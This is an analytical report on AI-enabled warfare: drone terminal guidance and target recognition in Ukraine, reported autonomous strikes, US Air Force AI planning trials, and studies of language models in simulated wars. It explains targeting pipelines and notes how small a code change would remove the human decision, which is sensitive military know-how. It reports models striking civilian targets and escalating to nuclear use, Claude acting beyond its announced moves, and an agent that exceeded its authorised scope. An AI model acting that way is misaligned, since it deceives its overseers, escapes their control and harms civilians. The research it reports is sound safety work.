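These figures hold only if the machines fail independently, and many failures at a beach would affect every machine at once. A storm can stop all the boats, and jamming can cut all the links. If every robot depends on the same reconnaissance and the same cleared lane, and each of those succeeds 90% of the time, the landing can't succeed more than 81% of the time, even with a thousand robots. The first boat to reach the beach also shows the defenders' drone pilots where to look for the rest.

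## Finding, recognising and hitting targets

In land combat, AI is used mostly in the last kilometre or so of a drone's flight. A pilot picks a target on the video, and software on board steers the drone into it, even if the radio link fails on the way. The fullest public description of these systems is Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, early 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews with military officials and manufacturers.

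The hardware is a computer board about the size of a bar of soap, sometimes with its own camera. Ukrainian firms sell it as an add-on for FPV drones, winged drones and gun turrets on ground robots.

### From picture to impact

In the most complete version, an attack goes like this:

1. An image model searches the video. The model is a neural network, a program that has learned from a large set of labelled pictures. It draws a box round each shape that resembles them and gives the box a class, such as "tank" or "infantry", and a score.
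2. The pilot picks one of the boxes, often by flipping a single switch.
3. A tracker finds the same object again in each new frame, perhaps 30 times a second.
4. Terminal guidance turns the object's position in the picture into commands for the motors.
5. If the link to the pilot fails, tracking and steering continue on board until the drone hits something.

The score measures how well a shape matches what the model has learned. The software shows the pilot only boxes that score above a threshold, which somebody has to set. Raising the threshold reduces the number of bushes marked as tanks but makes the software miss more real tanks, and no setting avoids both errors.

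To hit a moving vehicle, the drone has to aim ahead of it. Guided missiles commonly use a rule called proportional navigation, which also works from a camera picture:

a = N × V × ω

Here a is the sideways acceleration, V is the speed at which drone and target approach each other, ω is the rate at which the direction to the target turns, and N is a constant, usually between 3 and 5. Two objects collide if the direction from one to the other stays the same while the distance shrinks, so the drone turns just enough to keep that direction steady. A pilot has to do this by eye from delayed video. CSIS reports delays of two to three seconds, in which a truck at 40 km/h moves 22 to 33 metres.

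Many drones have no image-recognition model. The pilot finds the target, and the tracker locks on to that patch of the picture. The Russian Molniya, a cheap winged drone made of foam and plywood, works this way, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026). Its software follows a moving shape that contrasts with the background but does not classify it, so it could follow a tractor as well as a tank. Every mass-produced version has this basic software, and Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of the twin-engined Molniya-2 in September 2025.

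The Ukrainian VGI-9 module also helps the pilot fly through jamming before he has found a target. He can switch on a "cruise control" that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. After locking on to a target, he can still nudge the drone towards thinner armour for as long as the link lasts.

### Where the human decision falls

The pilot decides to attack when picking a box or a patch of the picture. In November 2025, a Ukrainian FPV drone lost its link and then hit what was probably a Russian tank, according to Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026). Nobody controlled the drone when it struck, but a person had chosen the vehicle, so the drone wasn't acting as an autonomous weapon.

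The situation can change after the pilot decides to strike. At 100 km/h, a drone that locks on to a tank from a kilometre away takes 36 seconds to reach it. If a civilian car pulls up beside the tank in that time, no one can steer the drone away without a working link.

The tracker may also switch targets. When a tank drives behind some trees, the software has to find it again, and a different tank may come out first. A tracker that searches for anything in the class "tank" will accept either one, so the drone may hit a tank that the pilot did not choose.

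Removing the human decision takes only a small change in the software. The program could pick the highest-scoring box inside a given area instead of waiting for the pilot to pick one. On a drone that already carries an image model, this might take a few lines of code and no new hardware. A drone with only a contrast tracker would need an image model first. Some Ukrainian firms are openly working towards this. ZIR System's module already detects targets and locks on to them from a kilometre away, and the company wants it to fly, search and attack by itself. Another manufacturer, The Fourth Law, has automatic targeting as the third of five steps in its plan for full autonomy.

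The consequences would be much larger than the change itself. If a pilot checks the boxes, a false one distracts him for a moment, but if nobody checks them, the drone attacks whatever is in the box. The change is also hard to see from outside, because a wreck with a camera and a fast computer could come from either kind of drone. To tell them apart, investigators need the code, or at least proof that the drone had no radio.

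A pilot can also leave part of the decision to the software, even when the software itself hasn't changed. In Радіо Свобода's report on AI at the front, one speaker is delighted that the software marks a target with a square from a kilometre away, even if you can't see the target yourself. A pilot who picks such a square relies on the software's label and may trust it too readily, which is known as automation bias.

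### Hit rates, ranges and prices

Ukrainian operators interviewed by CSIS said that small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed in only about 10–15% of missions, though highly skilled pilots reach 30–50%. The CSIS report's best-known figure is that autonomous navigation, which in the report mostly refers to terminal guidance, raises the success rate from about 10–20% to about 70–80%.

If every drone has the same chance p of hitting, independently of the others, an attacker needs 1/p drones per hit on average. An attacker who wants to be 90% sure of at least one hit needs more, namely the smallest n for which 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ is at least 0.9.

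| Chance of a hit (p) | Drones per hit on average (1/p) | Drones for a 90% chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 22 |
| 20% | 5 | 11 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 7 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 2 |

The guidance module cuts the average from 5–10 drones per hit to fewer than 2. This roughly agrees with another CSIS estimate, that one or two drones can now do the work of eight or nine. CSIS also describes the guided drones as "three to four times" more likely to succeed, but this fits only if the success rate without guidance is about 20%. If it is 10%, the improvement would be seven- or eightfold. The module saves a highly skilled pilot at most about two drones per hit, so it helps unskilled pilots most. This is consistent with the short training time, since soldiers can learn to use it in half an hour to a day.

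The Fourth Law's module costs around 50 to 100 dollars. If the drone itself costs 500 dollars, each hit costs about 3,300 dollars at a hit rate of 15%. Adding a 100-dollar module and raising the hit rate to 75% would cut that to 800 dollars. The module would pay for itself even if it raised the hit rate only to 18%, so it could be a good purchase even if the interview figures are badly exaggerated.

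The range at which drones can recognise targets has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in the best conditions. The portable jammers that protect valuable vehicles work within about 200–300 metres, so a drone that can't recognise anything until it is 300 metres away has almost no time to lock on before it meets the jamming. If recognition works from a kilometre away, the pilot of a drone flying at 100 km/h has about 25 seconds of clear video in which to choose a target.

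### Why interviews are weaker than trials

Bondar writes that people from several military organisations and companies agreed on the 70–80%. Some of them sell the modules, and others may have been repeating a figure they had heard elsewhere. A bigger problem is that the two hit rates may not measure the same thing. Suppose 100 drones take off, 40 crash or get lost before the pilot finds a target, and 75% of the remaining 60 hit it. A unit could accurately report a 75% success rate after lock-on, although only 45% of its drones hit anything. If the 10–20% for ordinary drones includes early losses and the 70–80% does not, the comparison overstates the module's benefit.

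Units may also save the modules for their best crews or for easy targets. A "hit" doesn't always destroy the vehicle. Operators speak of a "reasonable impact radius", meaning the drone will probably hit the tank, but not necessarily where the armour is thin. A trial could settle most of this by giving modules to crews at random, assigning them similar targets and counting every drone that takes off.

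It's also hard to say how many drones have this software. Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the total. Bondar estimated that it wanted to raise the share to at least half in 2025, or about a million drones, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Ukraine's defence ministry claimed in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, but a tenfold rise means little without the starting number. In the same month, Salon wrote that drones with AI functions were a small percentage of the millions both sides had deployed, but noted that reliable estimates don't exist.

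### Decoys, weather and people

Wood and colleagues argue that worries about weapons with this limited autonomy mostly concern reliability, predictability and targeting mistakes. All three get worse in unfamiliar scenes. An essay from the Hoover Institution explains that an image model's output is never completely certain, and is more likely to be wrong the more a scene differs from the model's training images.

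In war, the enemy creates unfamiliar scenes on purpose. Both armies put out inflatable tanks and dummy guns and hide the real ones. CSIS claims in one place that AI counters decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, and in another that decoys and camouflage confuse both algorithms and operators. Both claims could be true at different times, because developers retrain their models on the latest tricks and the enemy then invents new ones. Fog, rain, snow and darkness also make ordinary and infrared cameras less useful, and towns are full of objects that can hide a target or resemble one.

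Ukraine's defence ministry tests image models on pictures they weren't trained on, including tanks in camouflage, in bushes and under anti-drone nets. This is a good test of how a model copes with concealment, but the CSIS report gives no scores. Its only error rate is 1.6% false positives for Zvook, a network of microphones that recognises drones and missiles by their sound. Carvelli cites a figure of 91.8% for detecting mines in images, but it comes from a peacetime test.

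The ministry's test of September 2026 was closer to combat. Each drone had to detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle, lock on to it from at least 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot kept his hands off the controls, according to Hindustan Times. These requirements don't show how often drones meet them. They also don't cover false alarms, so a drone that hits the right vehicle every time could pass even if it would attack a tractor when no military vehicle is in view.

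People are harder to recognise than tanks, partly because they are small. If a drone's camera has a picture 1,280 pixels wide and a 60-degree field of view, each pixel covers about 90 centimetres at a distance of one kilometre. At that distance, a seven-metre tank is eight pixels long and a standing man is two pixels high. A raised hand, about ten centimetres wide, fills four pixels only when the drone is 30 metres away, which at 100 km/h is about one second before impact. A zoom lens would help, but many FPV pilots still watch low-resolution analogue video.

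Even a perfect image wouldn't show whether a person is a lawful target, because the software would still label a surrendering soldier "infantry". ZIR's software can also identify civilian cars, minivans and trucks, but a minivan may carry a mortar crew or a family. Under the rule of distinction, which requires attackers to tell fighters from civilians, the people inside matter more than the type of vehicle. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman says in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that the software compares camera images with stored examples but doesn't understand the situation as an operator would.

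### When most of the people in view are civilians

Where lawful targets are rare, even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a drone watches 1,000 people in a town, of whom 20 are lawful targets, and its software flags 95% of the targets and 5% of everyone else. It would flag 19 targets and 49 other people. These numbers are invented, and real software would probably do worse.

- True alarms: 0.95 × 20 = 19
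- False alarms: 0.05 × 980 = 49
- Share of alarms that are right: 19 / (19 + 49) ≈ 28%

The software has classified 950 of the 1,000 people correctly, so it is 95% accurate. But if the drone attacked everyone the software flagged, 72% of the people attacked would not be lawful targets.

The general formula is

share of alarms that are right = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

where s is the share of targets that the software catches, f is the share of other people whom it wrongly flags, and b is the share of people in view who are targets. For 90% of the alarms in the town to be right, f would have to fall from 5% to about 0.2%. Over a trench system where 900 of the 1,000 people are lawful targets, the original software would give 855 true alarms and 5 false ones, and 99% of its alarms would be right. Good results at the front are therefore poor evidence that the same software is safe to use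 in a town.

Looking at each person for longer helps less than one might expect, because the extra frames aren't independent checks. If a man carrying a pipe looks armed in one frame, he will probably look armed in the next 30. A pilot could reject the 49 false alarms, but only with enough time and a good enough picture for each.

Base rates also affect what Zvook's 1.6% false-alarm rate means. If 1.6% of alarms are false, air-defence crews can nearly always trust an alarm. But if 1.6% of harmless sounds set off an alarm, false alarms could far outnumber real ones, because the microphones pick up cars and birds all day.

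### Weapons said to have chosen their own targets

Automatic air defence existed before there were claims that weapons had chosen their own targets on land, where people live. Some of these claims have much better evidence than others.

The best-documented case is an attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Hindustan Times, drawing on a New York Times investigation, reports that Russian operators launched about six small winged drones towards a petrol station 14 km from the front. One missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, killing three.

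Ukrainian specialists who examined the wreckage found cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Two of the drones contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer sold to the public from 249 dollars. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) also reports that the software was unencrypted, so the investigators could read the object-recognition code. The investigators concluded that the drone had most likely picked out propane tanks, which its makers had trained it to recognise.

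This is much better evidence than a video or a manufacturer's claim. Without an antenna, no pilot could have guided the final approach. But Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) attributes the finding to the Ukrainian military and its investigators, and Ukraine has an interest in presenting Russian weapons as reckless. The code also shows only what the drone could recognise, so there is some doubt about which target it selected in its last seconds.

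Sources disagree about how much of the drone's targeting was autonomous. The weapons expert who wrote Salon's article calls it a less comprehensive form of autonomous targeting, because people selected the petrol station and the software only chose the aim point. Hindustan Times writes that the operators sent the drone to an area without designating a target. The disagreement is about whether the target was the station or a tank within it. If it was the station, the drone resembled an ordinary guided missile that picks the best point to hit. The drone counts as an autonomous weapon if it would have attacked any propane tank it found nearby, because it was then selecting targets itself. In either case, the deaths aren't clear evidence of a recognition error, since the drone apparently missed the object it had recognised.

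Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" used the V2U, another Russian winged drone with a Jetson Orin on board, as a fully autonomous weapon. The V2Us that Ukrainians intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems for the mobile-phone network, but those from October and November had no modem or other external link. The software reportedly included YOLOv5, a publicly available image model. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who has inspected recovered V2Us, estimated in May 2025 that Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 a day, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025).

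Nobody can steer a V2U that has no modem, but it could still fly to fixed coordinates and explode there without selecting a target. Evidence that the V2U selects its own targets therefore has to come from its software and its behaviour, and the evidence about its behaviour is thin. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. It is unclear how anyone on the ground could have known the planned route. V2Us intercepted in the following weeks still had modems, so an operator may have redirected the seven. Bondar suggests that the drones recognise one another by markings on their wings, but she infers this from how they look and fly.

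The evidence for a Ukrainian case is weaker still. In June 2026, InternetUA relayed a New Scientist article in which the drone developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi described an experiment near Bakhmut about two years earlier. He said the drones entered an assigned area, lost contact with their operators, then searched for and attacked targets. The developers say destroyed equipment and dead Russian soldiers lay in the area afterwards, but artillery and piloted drones leave the same traces. The date is also doubtful, because the article places the experiment during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, and the one around Bakhmut was in 2023.

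Russia's ZALA Aero says its Lancet attack drone hit a fast Ukrainian sea drone. It looks doubtful that AI flew the last stretch, though the Lancet's recent upgrades suggest it might have. Ukrainian specialists who studied the video told CSIS that the manoeuvres looked more like those of a human pilot.

### Does anything cover the whole kill chain?

CSIS found in early 2025 that none of Ukraine's own weapons routinely covered the whole kill chain by itself, and this still seems to be true in late 2026. The defence ministry says that a human decides whether to use AI guidance. An expert quoted by UNN expects that operators will still be needed in the medium term, at least to guide a weapon to the right area, because an error on a 200-kilometre flight could make it a danger to friendly troops or civilians.

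The finding is now doubtful for Russian weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, from mid-2026, states that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the drone itself and that Russia has come closest. A few pages later, it states that Russia is already fielding "fully autonomous systems". The two statements are compatible only if "end-to-end" means more than selecting and hitting a target. The paper does set a high standard, close to what Wood and colleagues call full-mission autonomy, and nobody has shown that the V2U meets it. But a weapon needs only to select and engage targets to count as autonomous. The Zaporizhzhia drones probably meet this lower standard, and the later V2Us may well meet it too.

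These judgements are less independent than they look. Bondar wrote or co-wrote all three CSIS papers, and she also told the New York Times that Zaporizhzhia was the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians with fully autonomous targeting. Her April report had already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U, so she presumably meant only that Zaporizhzhia was the first case to be documented.

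## Experiments on machine planning and human checking

Armed forces are testing whether AI can do some of the planning before combat, such as deciding which units go where, which targets matter and which weapons to use on them. In most proposals a person still approves the plan, so the result depends on how good the plans are and how often that person notices a bad one. Researchers can study both in controlled experiments, but the military trials have produced many more figures on planning than on human checking.

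### From an order to a plan

Many of the new planning tools use large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. One example is Thunderforge, which Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril are developing for American commands in the Pacific and Europe. According to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), it is meant to draft operation plans and orders and test them in automated wargames.

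A tool of this kind typically works like this:

1. Software combines the commander's order, the latest situation report and lists of units, weapons and rules into one long text, the prompt.
2. The model continues the text piece by piece. It calculates a probability for each possible next piece and draws one, so the same prompt can produce a different plan on the next run.
3. The prompt asks for a fixed format, such as unit, task, route, time and target, which other software can read. Officers call each such plan a course of action.
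4. Ordinary programs check whatever they can calculate, such as fuel and range, and discard plans that fail.
5. The tool ranks the remaining plans by how well they fit the commander's aims. A person picks one, changes it or rejects them all.
6. When new reports arrive, the tool adds them to the prompt and starts again.

Suppose the order is to take a bridge by dawn. The model may send one company across a ford upstream, because many written plans for attacking bridges include such a move. If the situation report mentions that the river is in flood, a good model will probably account for it. If nobody reported the flood, the plan will read just as well but will send the vehicles into a flooded river. Step 4 catches only the errors that somebody has written a check for.

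### The Air Force's planning trials

The fullest public figures on machine planning come from the US Air Force. Since April 2025 it has run two-week experiments in Las Vegas called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Participants in the first had to develop working software during the event, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign weapons to targets, then try the software in simulated combat. The Air Force keeps the companies anonymous and doesn't specify in its accounts how many of the tools use language models.

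In the Air Force's DASH 2 experiment in July 2025, six companies and a team of military programmers watched crews work without help, then built software to pick the best available weapon for a target. The final runs compared crews with and without the software, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). DASH 3, held that September, required the software to produce complete courses of action.

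| | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken by people | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Time taken by software | About 8 seconds | Under a minute |
| Usable plans from people | Error rate similar to the software's | 48% |
| Usable plans from software | About 70% for one company | 97% for the best tool |

Officers gave different figures for how much the software helped in DASH 2. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said it produced ten plans in 8 seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Those times imply a 120-fold gain in speed. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, claimed a sixteen-fold gain in speed and a thirty-fold gain in the number of solutions, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air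 Force DASH wargame*. Perhaps Claude counted only the computer's time, while Ohlund included the time people needed to use the result.

Not all the plans would have worked. Claude gave the example of using a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. Ohlund said that about 70% of the recommendations from one company's algorithm were valid, and estimated that one more correction would have raised the share to more than 90%.

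Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour for about 20 problems, or roughly 300 per problem. Reading 6,000 solutions at ten seconds each would take one person almost 17 hours, so battle managers had to rely on the software's ranking. Someone who looks at only the top five of 300 options can't tell whether a better one was ranked lower.

The gap in quality was much larger in DASH 3. The figures in the table come from the Air Force's own account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. But they compare the best machine tool with people's typical performance, and the Air Force hasn't published the other tools' results. A fair comparison would use the best crew and the best tool, or the average of each.

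Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) gives more reasons for caution. Ohlund deliberately set unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship, and allowed an hour for them. Most participants knew air operations best, and one had only two years' training. Because real networks and performance data are secret, crews used unclassified substitutes.

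People and software both received about 20 pages of briefing documents. Under pressure, people often forgot or misremembered what they had read. The software did not have this problem, but the developers of the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and converted the written passages into a form it could use. The result is good evidence that software can handle a large amount of new information, but weaker evidence that it plans better than an experienced staff doing familiar work.

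None of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's model. Without people to catch errors, software that got each step right 97% of the time would produce an error-free plan only about 67% of the time (0.97¹³), assuming the errors were independent.

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three functions for the first time: sorting incoming information, matching weapons and other capabilities to it, and generating courses of action. A captain said his team could finish five or six tasks in the 50 to 60 minutes that one task had taken a week earlier, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. The Air Force was still analysing the data. Henley's official account from July, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no performance figures.

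The U.S. Space Force's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes the tools as "directly translatable" to the Army, Navy and Marine Corps. The software may well be, since an army also has to match weapons to targets, but it is less clear that the results would carry over. An air planner handles a limited number of aircraft whose fuel and weapons are in a database. A ground commander has hundreds of soldiers, and no database records how tired they are or which of them have lost their nerve.

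### Strikes on civilians in simulated wars

A plan can be tactically valid and still break the law. Drinkall tested how often language models would choose unlawful targets in 90 simulated air wars. In each war, one model played all six fictional countries for 14 turns. Every turn, each country could choose three actions from a menu of 30, which ranged from messages and cyber operations to 15 kinds of strike. Five kinds of strike hit military targets, five hit purely civilian ones such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five hit "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians.

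Each model played 30 wars, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

| Model | Wars with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per war | Dual-use strikes per war |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 (Meta) | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 (Google) | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

All three models attacked civilian targets in some of the simulated wars, which violates the rule of distinction. The strikes on dual-use targets are harder to judge. Bombing a bridge may be lawful if the military gain outweighs the expected harm to civilians, but the simulation didn't contain enough detail to compare the two.

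In each war, six countries could each take up to three actions per turn for 14 turns, or 252 actions in total. A program choosing at random would have made about 42 civilian strikes per war, and even LLaMA-3.1 made far fewer. The strikes came in clusters, and wars with at least one civilian strike had about five on average, whichever model was playing. The models differed mainly in how often a war included any civilian strikes, and much less in how many strikes those wars had.

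Drinkall also assigned an expected number of civilian casualties to each strike on a dual-use or civilian target, based on the average of three real attacks. A bridge counted as 5, a railway station as 30 and a hospital as 210. The average expected casualties per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A single-question test can't detect this increase, which matters because planning tools such as Thunderforge revise their plans as a battle develops.

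Thirty wars per model is a small sample. The number of civilian strikes differed by a statistically significant amount only between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5, and it varied little by region. Drinkall points out that half of the options on the menu were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression. No people played the game, so nobody knows how staff officers would have done with the same choices. The models are also general-purpose products that are old by late-2026 standards. The study is more useful as a way to test a planning tool before an army buys it than as a forecast of what current tools would do.

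### Escalation and deadlines

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. Both models then chose a public announcement and a secret action, which didn't have to match, and acted at the same time. Occasionally the program replaced an action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

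Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two times an accident escalated an already extreme move by GPT-5.2.

For military planning in general, the effect of deadlines probably matters more than the use of nuclear weapons. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons only 17% of the time and lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline, it always used them and won 75%. The deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate their effect from the rest of the scenario. But most military orders have a deadline, such as the order to take the bridge by dawn, so a planner that seems cautious in a test without a deadline might behave very differently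 in use.

No model in any game used any of the eight concessions on the menu, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. The most accommodating action the models chose was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of all actions. On land, the right plan is sometimes to abandon a village, and testers could check whether a planning tool ever produces such a plan when its side is losing.

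Models give less alarming answers to single questions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Gemini recommended actual use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it was also the model most likely to recommend no escalation.

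In Payne's games, by contrast, Gemini used tactical nuclear weapons 79% of the time. The games averaged about 16 turns, and a model with a 1.9% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would do so at least once in about 26% of games (1 − 0.981¹⁶). The repeated turns therefore explain some of the gap. The opponent, the deadlines, the rules and the different versions of Gemini may explain the rest.

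Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts, so two officers who ask the same model the same question may get different advice without knowing it. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The language of the prompt can also matter. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

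Several of Jensen's co-authors work for Scale AI, one of the companies behind Thunderforge. The company has an interest in military use of these models, though results like these do little to promote them. The researchers who built the benchmark stress that they don't endorse using language models to make nuclear decisions.

### What the simulations leave out

Nobody in these experiments was afraid of dying. The DASH organisers put their crews under time pressure, but the worst consequence of a mistake was some embarrassment. In combat, a sound plan can fail because frightened troops refuse to leave their trench. Fear can also hold a commander back. King's College London reports that text from Claude and Gemini typically described nuclear weapons purely as a means to an end. Human players in abstract games may also discuss them this way. Drinkall cites a hypothesis that computerised wargames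 produce more escalation because they hide the harm to people.

The simulations also have no lasting consequences. Each run starts afresh, with no prisoners to feed, no bombed hospital to explain to an ally and no need to fight next month with the soldiers who survived. Designers can add penalties for such consequences, but then the results depend partly on the size of the penalties.

Payne's games included deception. Claude's announcements matched its actions 84% of the time when little was at stake, but in the nuclear phase it often went further than it had announced. Its opponents always saw correctly what it had done. On a real battlefield, the enemy also uses dummy guns, false radio traffic and night movement to make the situation report itself false, so a planner that reasons perfectly from that report can still attack dummies.

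Payne's models also faced an opponent that adapted, whereas DASH 2 used a generic scenario of one side against another. Neither experiment included a human enemy who had studied the planning tool. If an army plans with a commercial model, its enemy can buy access to the same model, test it on thousands of similar situations and prepare for the plans it proposes most often. The inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues found would make this harder, but a commander would be unlikely to want to rely mainly on random variation in the model's advice for protection.

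### The Scout AI demonstration

Scout AI, an American start-up, has connected planning software to real weapons. Wired reported in February 2026 on a demonstration at a military base in California. The demonstration used AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks by giving commands to other software. A person ordered the system to send a ground vehicle and two drones to destroy a truck. A large model divided the order into tasks and passed them to smaller models on board the machines. The vehicle drove along a dirt road, stopped and released the drones. One drone found the empty truck and blew it up.

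The person had chosen the target, but nobody steered the machines or told them how to carry out the order. The demonstration shows that software can turn an order in plain English into an explosion, at least once and in favourable conditions. It provides almost no information about reliability, because even if this was the first attempt, one success in one trial rules out only success rates below about 5% at the usual 95% confidence level. If the company rehearsed, or showed its best run, the demonstration rules out even less.

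It also left out the hardest parts of the task. Nobody jammed the links, and there was no report of a similar truck nearby with a family in it. An independent tester could add a second truck, move the first one, change the order halfway through or call the attack off, and then publish the results of every run.

Calling off an attack works only if the agents stay within their orders. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed. The tests weren't military, but an order to attack also sets a scope, such as one truck in one place. An agent that exceeds it may attack something its commander never approved.

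### Do people catch the mistakes?

If a share *e* of a tool's plans are bad and the person who checks them catches a share *c* of those, the share of plans that are bad and get through is

e × (1 − c)

About 3% of the best tool's plans in DASH 3 were unusable, so a checker who caught half of them would approve an unusable plan 1.5% of the time. With a tool that is right only 70% of the time, that figure would be 15%. The Air Force has published error rates for some of its tools, but not how many errors people caught.

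Trust in the software reportedly grew. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen began DASH 3 as a sceptic and came to see the software as a good starting point, although she called some of its plans only "80% solutions", so she had evidently noticed that something was missing. But growing trust is a poor measure of how well people check the plans, because people who have stopped looking for errors also trust the software.

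The unaided crews scored 48%, so it is unclear whether people who struggle to write a usable plan in 19 minutes can recognise a bad one in one minute. They may be able to, because spotting that an infrared weapon won't work in cloud is easier than finding a better weapon. It's much harder to notice a missing option, or a wrong number in a table that the checker hasn't read.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured this kind of mistake among 80 students in a flight simulator. Some of the students had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. It was usually right, but it failed to report some events that the instruments clearly showed. Students using the computer responded correctly to only 59% of these events, compared with 97% for students without it. When the computer recommended something wrong, students followed it about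 65% of the time, even though they had other instruments that they knew to be reliable. The difference of 38 percentage points between the two groups is very large, but the participants were students rather than pilots, so the exact figures may not carry over to trained crews.

*Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments in which more than 500 volunteers played drone operators. They saw a quick series of pictures, each labeled as an enemy or a civilian, then had to remember the label of one picture and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their minds. When it disagreed, they reversed their decision in most cases.

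A person who is right 70% of the time and gives way to 60% of random objections ends up right in 46% of the disputed cases (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6), which is worse than tossing a coin. The experiment deliberately made people unsure by showing the pictures very briefly. Deferring to a second opinion is often sensible when one is unsure, but these people made the mistake of deferring to advice that was random. An operator with blurred video and new software may be unable to tell whether the software's advice is any better.

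Experience with AI can change how much people defer to it. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an algorithm. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. If this holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could make them worse at checking an algorithm's advice for a while.

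Distrust also causes errors. The War Zone describes DARPA tests of AI assistants in fighter cockpits, in which at least one pilot turned the assistant off before it could help because he thought it would endanger him. Wood and colleagues add action bias, people's preference for doing something over waiting, to the risks of decision-support systems. A ranked list of ten strikes may encourage this bias if it omits the option not to strike. Wood and colleagues also cite an argument that people should defer to such systems under certain conditions. Deferring makes sense when a tool's known error rate is lower than the person's, but nobody has published error rates for most military planning tools.

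### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Combat incidents lack the controls of an experiment, but the people involved faced real missiles. The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose computer tracks and classifies flying objects and can fire at them automatically or after a crew member approves. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. In early April, Patriot missiles destroyed an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

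In 2004, Britain's Ministry of Defence published the findings of its inquiry into the Tornado. The computer had classified the descending jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The system signalled the jet to identify itself and got no answer, probably because the jet's equipment had failed. The battery's communications equipment hadn't arrived, so the crew had no wider picture of the air traffic. They believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

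A person in the loop fired at a friendly aircraft. The inquiry found that training had taught the crew to recognise general threats, react quickly and trust the system, but had not focused on identifying false alarms. Automation bias partly explains the error, as do broken or missing equipment and an overly broad rule for classifying missiles. Even a sceptical crew would have had little information to check the computer against.

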